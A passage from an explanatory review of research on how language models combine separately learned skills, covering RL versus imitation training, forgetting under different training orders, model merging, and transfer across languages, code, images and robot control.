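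| Experiment | Parameters | Practised during RL | Taught beforehand | Better at combining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, first version | 8 billion | Single functions | Single functions | No |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | Single skills | No extra training | Slightly, for some pairs |
| He and colleagues, first version | 4–8 billion | Single operations | No extra training | Little or not at all |
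| Yuan and colleagues, second version | 8 billion | Chains of two | Single functions | Yes |
| He and colleagues, second version | 4–8 billion | Longer sequences | No extra training | Yes |
| *Select and Improve*, first version | 1.5 billion | Chains of three to five | Single problems | No |
| *Select and Improve*, second version | 1.5 billion | Chains of three to five | Single problems and chains of two | Yes |
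| Abdulsalam and colleagues, circuits | 4 billion | Problems of mixed difficulty | Single steps | Yes |

RL on single skills did little for combining them in any of these studies. Yuan and colleagues make this point about *OMEGA*, whose training did not reward the model for combining skills. The studies disagree about RL on combined problems, which worked for Yuan and colleagues without earlier practice at chaining but failed in *Select and Improve*. No published experiment isolates the cause of this disagreement, so the explanations below are inferences from the differences between the two studies.

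Model size could play a part, since the algebra model was the smallest pretrained model in the table, but size alone doesn't separate the successes from the failures. RL taught Abdulsalam and colleagues' first model to use shortcuts, though it was even smaller, with roughly 40 million parameters. The failure Ma and Anand report comes from a study of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

The difficulty of the first RL problems fits the results better. Yuan and colleagues' model started at about 5% accuracy on chains of three, so it presumably did at least as well on the chains of two it practised. At 5%, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of including a success. *Select and Improve* started RL on chains of three to five parts.

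For example, a model that performs each part perfectly but carries a result into the next part correctly only 10% of the time would solve 10% of two-part problems, 1% of three-part problems and 0.01% of five-part problems. With eight attempts per problem, 57% of groups would include a real success on two-part problems, compared with 8% on three-part problems and under 0.1% on five-part ones. On algebra problems with three or more parts, lucky guesses would also outnumber real successes.

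The earlier training may have mattered too. Yuan and colleagues taught their model the functions using answers it had written itself, while the algebra model learned from solutions in one fixed format. Imitating that format may have made the algebra model less likely to try anything else, including chaining skills together.

One could test the difficulty explanation by starting RL on two-part problems with the algebra model that had never seen a chain. If the model learned those and then moved on to longer chains, the two papers' results would be consistent. If it still failed even though it genuinely solved some of the problems, the difference would have to come from the task or the earlier training. It would help if researchers reported how often a model solves the RL problems before training starts, and how often guessing would solve them.

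### Why imitation often does worse

RFT also learns from a model's own successes, so it's surprising that it did so much worse than RL in the string experiment. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar difference. Their RFT model improved faster at first, then levelled off, while the RL model kept improving, particularly on the harder problems.

The RL model hadn't simply tried more shortcuts. The RFT model tried plenty, but many of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace this to the way the two methods treat failures. GRPO compares good and bad attempts at the same problem, and makes a feature more or less likely according to

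(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with the feature).

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and five of the six failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 50% − 83% = −33 points, so GRPO discourages it. RFT discards the failures and trains on both successes, including the invalid shortcut in one of them. The calculation leaves out several details of real GRPO training, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

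He et al. compared RL with SFT on program-generated worked solutions. SFT did well on problems of the size it was trained on but much worse on larger ones, while RL held up better. Kong et al. argue more generally that SFT often ties a model to the reasoning it has seen, while RL helps it recombine familiar steps in new ways.

Imitation can still work well. RFT on combined problems greatly improved one of Yin and colleagues' models, though they tested it on the same kind of combination it had practised. Yuan and colleagues used a harder test, with functions that had never appeared in a practice chain.

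The choice of examples also matters. Ma and Anand gave an 8-billion-parameter model SFT examples of two-step programs that no single operation could replace. It then solved 18.3% of new two-step tasks within 64 attempts. When trained instead on programs with a one-step equivalent, it solved 0.6%. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Pruthi and colleagues had found that such equivalences can inflate test scores, and here they also seem to make the training data nearly useless.

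But their models improved little on tasks longer than the examples. Adding 500 three-step examples raised success on three-step tasks from 1.0% to 10.6%, while success on four-step tasks stayed between 1% and 3%. In contrast, Yuan and colleagues' RL model learned from chains of two and improved on chains of three and four.

### New abilities or old ones made more likely

These experiments are part of a wider dispute that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL using pass@k. The trained models did better with few attempts, but their lead shrank with more attempts. They argue that RL mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

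Suppose RL raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 2% to 60% per attempt. With a single attempt, this is a large improvement. With 256 attempts, the original model would solve the problem at least once 99.4% of the time, so the trained model would seem to have gained almost nothing.

Yuan and colleagues reply that this pattern appears mainly on problems the original model can already solve. In their test, the trained model's lead shrank with more attempts on single functions and chains of two, but grew on longer chains. For chains of five, the lead was 4 points with one attempt and about 25 with 1,024. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could hide such a gain.

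The trained model's growing lead doesn't show that the original model could never succeed. If the original model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the lead will widen over the first thousand attempts and shrink only much later. Abdulsalam and colleagues add that Yuan and colleagues started with a large pretrained model, so RL might have amplified habits of combining that the model had picked up in pretraining.

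Abdulsalam and colleagues avoid that problem in their own experiment because they controlled the pretraining data. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model failed on all 32 problems in at least 32,768 attempts altogether, so its average success rate was probably below about 1 in 10,000. They conclude that RL assembled complete solutions from weak ingredients. This position lies between the view that RL invents new reasoning and the view that it merely reweights old solutions.

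*Select and Improve* supports the reweighting view more strongly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught one model to solve problems both forwards and backwards, without giving it a rule for when to use each method. RL raised its score on long problems from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly because it learned to choose the right method for each problem. A model that had learned only to work forwards improved only from 57.0% to 58.3%. The researchers saw no new methods emerge during RL. Ma and Anand also found that RL's advantage over SFT was just 2.1 points with 64 attempts and disappeared at 256 or more.

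To test this, Sun and colleagues trained models on problems that could be solved with a familiar method, then gave them similar-looking problems that needed a different one. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. On one set of matrix problems, accuracy started at 70% and fell by 30 points after RL, so practising the familiar method seems to have made the model worse at finding another.

Part of the dispute is about words, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in a strict sense RL can always be described as reweighting. It is more useful to ask whether someone could have found the ability by sampling the model before RL. Sampling was enough for the easier string problems, but a thousand attempts at each of the hardest symbol problems were not. A developer who sees no successes in a thousand attempts therefore can't rule out that RL will produce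 the ability, especially if the training includes easier problems that need some of the same steps.

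## How the order of training changes what survives

A model can combine two skills only if it still has both when training ends. Training on the second skill can erase the first, leave it in the weights but make it harder to bring out, or strengthen it.

### Why training on B affects A

A language model doesn't keep each skill in its own set of weights. Training on B adjusts whichever weights reduce B's errors, and many of these also affect A. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two tasks, which list how fast each task's loss rises as each weight increases. A small training step on B subtracts η × g_B from the weights, where η is the step size. This changes A's loss by about

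−η × (g_A · g_B).

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the step on B also improves A, and if it is negative, the step makes A worse.

Sometimes no single set of weights can perform both tasks well. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) studies this case in small electrical networks. Task A requires the output 1 for the input (1,0) and 0 for (0,1), and task B requires the reverse. Forgetting is task A's loss after training on B minus its loss before. Because these two tasks conflict, no order of training could avoid forgetting.

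In other cases, some weights would work for both tasks, but training on one task and then the other misses them. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero. Task A is solved when the first weight is 1, and task B is solved when the two weights add up to 0. Training on A gives (1, 0). Training on B then lowers both weights equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5), which undoes half of the progress on A, even though (1, −1) solves both tasks. If training returns to A and then B, the weights become (1, −0.5) and then (0.75, −0.75), and they approach (1, −1) with further rounds. Mixing the tasks or repeating old examples can therefore prevent forgetting when the tasks are compatible.

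### Four stages in one model

*ACLArena* follows Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, through four stages of training. The model was first trained on mathematics with RL. It then learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and after that to serve simulated shop customers with up to fifteen software tools. Both stages began with RFT and continued with RL. The last stage used RL to train the model to follow instructions with constraints that a program can check.

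| After training on | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (Natural Questions) | E-commerce (τ³-Bench retail) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6.46 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.83 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.33 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| E-commerce | 6.04 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Mathematics training raised the search score from 13.3 to 22.0 before the model had any search training. It also raised a general-knowledge score from 65.1 to 79.0, so the model may have learned to reason before answering, which would help on many tests. Search training then did little harm to mathematics, but e-commerce training returned both mathematics and search to about where they had started.

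To see what had changed, the researchers took answers the model generated after its mathematics stage and checked whether later versions still ranked the same next token first. On AIME, the mathematics version was fairly confident at 95% of positions, and later versions nearly always agreed with it there. At the uncertain positions, agreement fell to 74% after the imitation part of the search stage and to 67% after the imitation part of the e-commerce stage. The RL that followed imitation in each stage hardly changed these figures. Imitation also moved the weights 3 to 7 times as far as RL typically did.

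These measurements suggest that imitation caused most of the change, but they don't explain why mathematics scores fell so far. The larger drop in agreement came with a loss of 2.5 points on AIME, and the smaller drop with a loss of 17 points. The test supplies the earlier text at every position, so it can't show how one bad choice leads to a wrong answer when the model writes the whole answer itself.

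### Lost skills and hidden ones

The final stage, instruction training, contained no search training but raised the search score from 14.6 to 33.5. Most of this rebound could be a general benefit of instruction training rather than a hidden skill coming back, because the same training also raised the base model's score from 13.3 to 26.4. On the other search benchmarks, the base model with only instruction training did as well as the model that had been through all four stages (45.1 against 44.9 on simple questions, and 25.3 against 25.0 on questions that need several searches).

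The smaller rebound in mathematics is better evidence of a hidden skill. Instruction training alone cut the base model's AIME score from 6.46 to zero but raised the four-stage model's score from 6.04 to 10.21, so something from the earlier stages probably survived the e-commerce training.

Briefly retraining the model on A tests this more directly. If it relearns A much faster than an equally capable model learns A for the first time, it had retained part of A. In the two-weight example, the weights after training on B are already halfway back to values that work for A.

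*ACLArena* tests distillation, a form of retraining in which a student model writes its own attempts and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. With the search-stage version as teacher, the e-commerce version's search score rose from 14.6 to 48.4, slightly above the teacher's own. Its mathematics score also rose, from 6.04 to 15.62, although this retraining used only search tasks, but its e-commerce score fell from 34.0 to 15.8. Distilling all four stage versions into the final model worked better. After 100 training steps, the model scored 21.25 in mathematics and 45.2 in search, and lost only about 2 points in e-commerce.

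Retraining restored the scores, but the researchers did not measure how quickly the base model would have learned search from the same teacher. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of its search skill the model recovered and how much it learned again.

### Chat and mathematics in both orders

*ACLArena* used only one order of stages. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen-2.5-7B on chat and mathematics in both orders. Training on mathematics second sharply reduced the chat score, while training on chat second did less damage to mathematics.

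The first stage also limited what the model gained from the second. The model that learned chat after mathematics scored 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained only on chat. In the other order, the shortfall in mathematics was 1.3 points. Cai and colleagues attribute this difference to the range of answers the model tries. Mathematics training tends to narrow that range, which leaves RL less to reinforce, while chat training tends to widen it. They recommend training on chat first, which gave slightly better results on average but made the model forget more of the first skill.

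Mixed training didn't solve the problem either. With the same total number of training steps, it generally gave better chat scores and worse mathematics scores than sequential training, and neither method matched the models trained on one skill. Even a mix with 90% mathematics did worse in mathematics than training on mathematics alone. The gradients often had a negative dot product, so each skill was partly undoing the other's progress within a single step. When two gradients conflict, Cai and colleagues replace g_A with

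g_A − (g_A · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) × g_B,

and change g_B in the same way. This removes the part of each gradient that works against the other skill. Applied separately to each module of the network, it improved average scores over ordinary mixing by 4.5 points for Qwen and 4.3 for Llama.

*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) also reports that the order matters. It trained models on three families of puzzles in turn, with 240 steps for each family, and the two orders it tried gave noticeably different results. With either order, the model did worse on its weakest task than with joint training. But the joint training used the paper's own improved method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the tasks in sequence.

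The amount of training can also determine which order looks best. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) reversed its own conclusion after matching the amount of training between orders. It argues that a ranking of orders holds only for a stated amount of training.

### Documents and questions

Order can matter even when the model forgets nothing. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote a six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people, giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and workplace. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. To answer, the models had to combine facts from the first stage with a skill from the second, without having seen the two together.

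It answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When the biographies and the training questions were mixed from the start, it answered 86.6%.

Allen-Zhu and Li found the cause of the failure by checking how early in a biography each fact could be read from the model's internal state. With one biography per person, the employer became readable only just before it appeared in the text. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person, so it couldn't retrieve the employer from a question that gave only the name. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the models could recite the biographies almost perfectly and fine-tuning methods that left the original weights frozen helped only slightly.

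Rewording the biographies fixed this without changing the order of the stages.

| Biographies for each person | Correct answers when questions came later |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

In the last case, the model's internal state revealed nearly every fact as soon as it had read the person's name. Rewording the biographies of only some people also improved answers about the others. A developer can therefore keep the usual order if the first stage presents its material in enough different ways.

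Mixed training may have worked for a less appealing reason: the model first learned the facts from the questions, which made up 80% of the training entries. It connected those facts to the biographies only later, which let it answer questions about the remaining people.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tried teaching the questions first. They trained Llama-2 7B on Wikipedia articles about 2023 films and tested it on 256 films whose questions it had never practised. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, and "practice" there means practice questions about the other films.

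| Order of training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 9.5% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% |
| Everything mixed | 39.4% |
| Practice questions, then practice articles, then test articles | 32.5% |
| Practice questions and articles mixed, then test articles | 45.4% |
| Practice questions, then questions and articles mixed, then test articles | 48.1% |

Jiang and colleagues argue that a model that already knows what people ask will store new articles in a more useful form. The model in the fourth row did worse than those in the last two because it forgot the practice questions. It had learned them almost perfectly, but training on the matching articles cut its accuracy on them to 30%. Mixing the questions with the articles kept the model from forgetting them.

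But forgetting does not explain the weak result in the second row. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test articles during the question stage, accuracy stayed at 30.2%.

The amount of practice also affects this comparison. The mixed practice in the fifth row lasted three passes through the data, and with one pass the score was 33.3%. The usual order had one pass through the questions, although Jiang and colleagues report that more passes usually made its results worse. Their tests of order inside the practice stage give cleaner evidence. With three passes in each case, putting every question before its article gave 45.9%, and putting it after gave 43.2%. The gap was larger when all three copies of a question came before all three copies of its article (38.2%) or after them (27.2%).

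### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes some examples from earlier stages into later ones. In *KV-Skill* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B learned three skills in turn, and its score on the first skill fell from 78.7 to 76.3. With replay, the score was 80.3 instead. A control run with matching extra training but no replay reached 78.3, so roughly half of the benefit came from the extra training.

This comparison used a single training run, and the method stores skills in a shared add-on to the model, so the result may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning. The same add-on later held eleven skills with replay and averaged 78.1, compared with 77.8 when each skill had its own add-on, but the mathematics skill still dropped from 76.9 to 73.4.

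*ACLArena* tested something close to replay by fine-tuning its final model on successful answers from four separately trained specialists. Scores rose to 22.29 in mathematics and 48.3 in search, but fell from 29.6 to 22.3 in e-commerce and from 84.8 to 53.6 in instruction following, even though the training data included examples of every skill.

### Forgetting under RL and imitation

Several studies find that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one new task at a time and measured the average drop in scores on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. SFT caused larger drops than RL for a similar gain on the new task. Lowering SFT's learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then scored lower on the new task.

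Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, saw the same pattern and looked for a quantity that predicts it. The best predictor was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's answers. They measured this with the KL divergence,

KL = Σ π₀(y) × log[π₀(y) / π(y)],

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training.

They illustrate the idea with a network that looks at a handwritten digit and, if it is even, may name any even digit. Suppose the network starts by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. After training, it could spread 99% evenly over the five even digits, for a KL divergence of about 1.6 from the starting distribution. Or it could put 99% on the digit 0, for a divergence of about 3.8. Both are right at least 99% of the time. RL rewards any even digit, so it tends to find a distribution close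 to the first. SFT pushes the network towards the labels it receives, which may be close to the second.

The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this small setting and 71% in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the SFT labels to minimize the divergence, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage seems to come from the answers it trains on rather than from the algorithm. Chen and colleagues likewise found that SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, but that answers written once by the original model were not enough.

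The chat and mathematics experiment shows that RL can still cause serious forgetting. The skill at risk there came from a recent RL stage, while Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues mostly measured abilities the model had before their training began. A skill from a short recent stage might be more fragile, but neither study tests this. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) comes closer to testing it, because it trains a model on seven kinds of image question in turn, and it also finds less forgetting with RL.

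### What order predicts about combinations

When forgetting lowers the success rate of a component skill, the product rule gives a rough forecast of success on a combined task. Suppose a shop customer's request also required a Wikipedia search. From the scores in *ACLArena*, the rule predicts success on 0.9% of such requests after the search stage, 5.0% after the e-commerce stage and 9.9% at the end. The final model should therefore be the best of the sequence at this combination, although both of its skills are below their peaks. A single model as good as the separate specialists would reach 16.6%.

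Such a forecast failed badly in the biography experiment. The model recited the biographies almost perfectly and answered nearly all the questions it had trained on, so the rule predicts a score close to 100%, but the actual score was 9.7%. The order of training changed how well the skills worked together, which is the factor c in the repaired product rule. Teaching a skill first seems to help when that skill determines how the model should store later material. The stack task in Shinnick and colleagues' experiments also fits this pattern, since it was useful only before the model had finished learning from web text.

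A model that keeps both skills may still be unable to combine them. The method that did best in *ACLArena* freezes a shared model and trains a separate small add-on for each stage. It scored 49.7 in search and 32.9 in e-commerce, nearly as high as the specialists. But it chooses only one add-on, based on the tools and instructions it is given, and *ACLArena* acknowledges that the method hasn't been tested on a task that needs several.

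The two experiments with documents test whether a model can combine what it has learned, because it must give facts in a form it practised only on other facts. The other studies of order and forgetting described here score each skill on its own benchmark. None of them tests, for example, whether a model trained on search and then e-commerce can handle a refund that depends on something it has to look up. Testing models on such requests after each stage, with equal amounts of training in both orders and in a mixed run, would show whether order affects the combination beyond its effect on each skill.

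## Combinations across languages, images, code and robot control

A language model can learn mathematics from English text and learn French from French web pages. If it then solves a mathematics problem written in French, it has combined skills learned from different data. Developers depend on such combinations because they have far more worked solutions in English than in Swahili, and far more web pages than recordings of robots.

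The models in this section are more useful than those in the string experiments, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Researchers can rarely check whether the pretraining data already included the combination, and a higher score on a combined task may only mean that the model got better at everything.

### Reasoning in many languages

A model trained mostly on English needs little fine-tuning to follow instructions in other languages from its pretraining data. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes two studies from 2024 that showed this. Kew and colleagues found that fine-tuning on two or three languages was enough. Shaham and colleagues found that 40 non-English examples could help a model match one tuned on a single language. In the first study, the benefit for each language depended largely on how well pretraining had covered it, so the fine-tuning probably elicited an ability the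 model already had.

Reasoning skills learned in one language can also carry over to another. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used RL to train models on reasoning puzzles in one language and tested them in others. Training on French puzzles raised the French score by 25.6 points. Training only on Spanish puzzles raised the French score by 24.6 points, so almost none of the gain depended on practising in French. The reward in this comparison favoured reasoning in English, so the model had to understand the French question but didn't have to reason in French.

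Transfer from other languages was weaker for Swahili and Telugu, and training in the language itself helped more. The model may understand Swahili less reliably, which would lower the combined score under the product rule. Or pretraining may have included plenty of mathematics in French but little in Swahili, so that only the Swahili puzzles required a new combination. Asking the model to translate the puzzles into English could separate these explanations. If it translated them well but still couldn't solve the originals, the difficulty would lie in combining the skills.

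Training only on English mathematics gives mixed results on mathematics in other languages. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reports that in some languages supervised fine-tuning brought little benefit or lowered scores, while reinforcement learning more often raised scores. This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting.

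English training can also look better than it is when it uses more data. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), English training seemed to have an advantage for widely used languages when it had 20 times as many examples. With equal amounts, models tested in languages other than English did better after training on translated examples than on the English originals, by an average of 44.9% on MATH-500 and 21.2% on MMLU-ProX, a test of general knowledge.

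A model that can reason and can write in a language may still not reason in that language. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that models often reasoned in English when the question was in a language that their reasoning training hadn't covered. Adding multilingual answers without reasoning to the training data made the models more accurate and more likely to reason in the question's language. The models seem to have learned from these answers to match the language of the question, and then done the same when reasoning. The best results came when these answers made up around 20–30% of the training data. With a larger share, the models increasingly skipped the reasoning.

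Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) offer a possible reason why reasoning carries over in *Positional Cognitive Specialization*. They taught Javanese and Sundanese to Llama 2 7B while changing only some of its 32 layers. The last layers mattered most for translating words into the new language, and the first layers for translating out of it. Training only the first four and last four layers brought scores within 2–3% of those from training the whole model. Training the eight middle layers barely changed word translation scores.

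Earlier studies suggest that the middle layers perform computations shared across languages. If so, training a model to reason in English could improve those layers and also help it reason in Javanese, although Salim and colleagues didn't test this.

### Code and reasoning

Many developers include code in pretraining even when they aren't building a programming assistant, because they believe it improves reasoning in general. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) seemed to support them. A model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on text and code, did better on most reasoning tasks than a text-only model with 13 billion. But *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) points out that the model trained on code had also seen more data, about 42 billion tokens compared with 26.5 billion.

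Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, made a fairer comparison. They trained one model on 400 billion tokens of text and another on 200 billion tokens of code, followed by 200 billion of text with 10% code mixed in to preserve the benefits of the first stage. The second model was trained on less than half as much ordinary text but scored 8.8% higher on natural-language reasoning, a relative gain that would raise a score of 50 to 54.4. A model trained on equal parts code and text throughout scored only 3.2% higher than the text-only model. Starting with code helped both models with 470 million parameters and models with 2.8 billion.

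However, the model that started with code also did better on open-ended writing prompts, as scored by a language model. Code may therefore have improved the model generally, not just its reasoning. The reasoning tests also didn't require any programming, so they show one skill helping another, not the model combining the two.

Petty and colleagues found a more selective effect. They trained models with 374 million parameters on different shares of code, using five random seeds for each. In one series, code replaced text within a fixed total of 132 billion tokens. In the other, they added code to 132 billion tokens of text and compared these models with ones given extra text instead. More code improved arithmetic and the translation of sentences into formal notation but could harm performance on grammar, word forms and factual knowledge, which is hard to explain as a general improvement.

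The formal-notation tests also come closer to testing untrained combinations. For example, a model fine-tuned on sentences in which "hedgehog" appears only as an object must translate one in which it is the subject. Ordinary text also uses "hedgehog" as a subject, so only the pairing with the formal notation is new. Earlier models of similar size correctly translated about 90% of sentences with a familiar word in a new role, but almost none with a familiar phrase in a new position. Code reuses the same names and functions in many arrangements, so it may give a model practice at combining parts.

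Later studies have not settled how much code training data should contain. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to half the data could be Python without lowering scores on language tasks, and that scores rose sharply on tasks that require keeping track of a changing situation. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) puts the best share of code for language reasoning at 15–25%.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that billion-parameter models trained on a larger share of code tended to have worse physical common sense and better social reasoning. The correlations were −0.94 for one physical test and 0.51 for one social test. But they rest on only three shares of code (25%, 35% and 45%), so a strong correlation could easily arise by chance, and the paper warns that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. It is also unclear which features of code matter.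 *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists regular syntax, abstract structure and style as candidates.

Solving a mathematics problem by writing a program requires skill in both mathematics and programming. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) tested this combination in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens of code and 150 billion of mathematics. The model answered school problems from GSM8K and harder ones from MATH, either in words or by writing Python.

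| Training | GSM8K in words | GSM8K with Python | MATH in words | MATH with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 5.9% | 12.4% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9% | 17.4% | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6% | 19.7% | 12.1% | 13.5% |

The sequential model was better at answering in words, but the mixed model was better at the combined task of solving problems with Python. On MATH, the mathematics stage more than quadrupled the sequential model's score in words but slightly lowered its score with Python, probably because the model had forgotten some of its programming. Most studies of training order lack this kind of test. However, it doesn't test an untrained combination, because the prompts included examples of such programs and public code contains a lot of arithmetic.

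### Merging separately trained models

If a developer trains two copies of a model, one on A and one on B, neither skill can overwrite the other during training. The developer can then merge the copies by adding both sets of weight changes to the original model. If θ₀ is the original set of weights, and θ_A and θ_B are the weights after training, the merged weights are

θ = θ₀ + α_A × (θ_A − θ₀) + α_B × (θ_B − θ₀),

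where α_A and α_B determine how much of each change to keep. Researchers call this task arithmetic. It makes a useful comparison with sequential training because neither copy practises the two skills together.

In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) merged two copies of Llama-7b, one trained on mathematics and the other on code. Each copy stored its changes in LoRA form, as products of small matrices. The researchers learned a separate α for each layer by training on a small sample of both datasets, with no problems that combined the two skills. They tested the merged model on GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with awkward numbers, such as five pies cut into 425,558 pieces each. The model had to write a program for each problem, which a computer then ran.

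| Model | Score on GSM-Hard |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% |
| Trained on code | 8.0% |
| Trained on mathematics | 14.2% |
| Trained on both, mixed | 18.8% |
| Merged | 21.1% |

Code training added 2.1 points and mathematics training added 8.3. Prabhakar and colleagues reason that the two copies together could solve at most 16.3% of the problems, so the merged model must have solved some that neither copy could. This assumes that each copy could still solve every problem the original model could. Without that assumption, the copies could together solve up to 22.2%, if they solved none of the same problems. Such a small overlap is unlikely, so the conclusion is probably right, but the scores don't prove it.

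Independent improvements can also produce a combined gain larger than the sum of the separate gains. Code training multiplied the original score of 5.9% by 1.36, and mathematics training multiplied it by 2.40. If the two improvements are independent, the product rule predicts a combined score of 5.9% × 1.36 × 2.40, or about 19.3%, which is close to the observed score.

The test prompt included eight problems solved with code, which also helped the model combine the skills. The merged model wrote code over 99% of the time, while the mixed model sometimes didn't, so part of the merged model's advantage came from following the required format.

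Merging can fail because each copy learns without the other's changes. In the earlier two-weight example of forgetting, both weights start at zero, where task B is already solved. Training one copy on B therefore changes nothing, while training the other on A gives (1, 0). Adding the two changes also gives (1, 0), which solves A but no longer solves B.

The details of the method matter as well. Prabhakar and colleagues got worse results when they set every α to 0.5. Two other merging methods did worse than mixed training on the mathematics-and-code task. Both add the small LoRA matrices before multiplying them:

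(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂)ᵀ = B₁A₁ᵀ + B₂A₂ᵀ + B₁A₂ᵀ + B₂A₁ᵀ.

The last two terms belong to neither copy's training, which may be one reason for the poor results.

Merging was also unreliable when the researchers trained copies on differently formatted versions of one task and tested the result on new formats. Copies trained on one pair of formats merged well, but those trained on another pair failed with every merging method. With three formats, every method did worse than mixed training. Merging had been just as uneven on Yin and colleagues' letter tasks.

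### From text to images

In *X-Reasoner*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning practice on text alone helps a model answer questions about pictures. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images and text. They trained it without images, first with SFT on 114,000 worked solutions and then with RL on 57,000 mathematics questions.

| Training | Text questions (MMLU-Pro) | Image questions (MMMU-Pro) |
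|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 38.3% |
| SFT | 50.4% | 40.4% |
| RL | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| SFT, then RL | 53.3% | 42.5% |

A model can answer some image questions from the wording alone, so better guessing might explain the gain. Liu and colleagues hid the images, asked both the original and the trained model each question three times, and removed the questions that a model could consistently answer. On the remaining 1,471 of 1,730 questions, the original model scored 33.4% and the trained model 36.4%. The training evidently helped with questions that need the image, though some that a model could guess only occasionally may have remained.

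Scores on image questions rose roughly in step with scores on text questions, as one would expect if the model's reasoning had improved in general. The original model could already answer many image questions, so the combination wasn't new to it. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues' model scored 43.0% on MMMU-Pro, beating several models of similar size that had trained on images, the best of which scored 40.7%. Those models came from other teams and differed in many ways, so the result doesn't show that training on text works better than training on images.

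*Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025) reports a far worse result with models from the same family. After SFT on tasks presented as text, the models scored much lower when the same tasks came as images, by over 94 points in the worst case. Models trained with RL on text did better, but a gap remained.

Liu and colleagues improved the model's existing reasoning by training it on a large and varied set of problems, while in the second study the model learned particular tasks in one form and was tested on them in another. A skill can depend on the form in which the model learned it, as the facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies did. More varied training might reduce that dependence, but neither study tests this.

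Training on images doesn't necessarily help with text. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on image questions lowered scores on two text-only mathematics tests. Rewarding visual perception and reasoning separately made the drop smaller.

### Robots

Robot data is scarce, so developers often start with a model trained on web images and text, then train it on recordings of robots until it can output movements. In 2023, Zitkovich, Yu and colleagues claimed in *RT-2* that such a model could use knowledge from the web to control a robot. In this early work, the knowledge that transferred was mostly about what objects are. A robot might reach for an object whose name never appeared in its robot data, but performing a new task remained much harder.

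*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest results so far on new tasks. The model, built at the company Physical Intelligence, has about 5 billion parameters. It trained on recordings from many kinds of robots, including failed attempts, and on videos of people and material from the web. Labels described the speed and quality of each recorded attempt, so the model could learn from poor attempts without imitating them when asked for good ones. A second model, pretrained on web images and videos, can generate pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

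In one test, a model had to fold a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms. Its training data showed folding only on smaller, lighter robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators. They also had experience with the smaller robots and were trying the task on the large arms for the first time. On the small robots, operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. The model instead grasped the cloth from directly above, which suited the large arms better.

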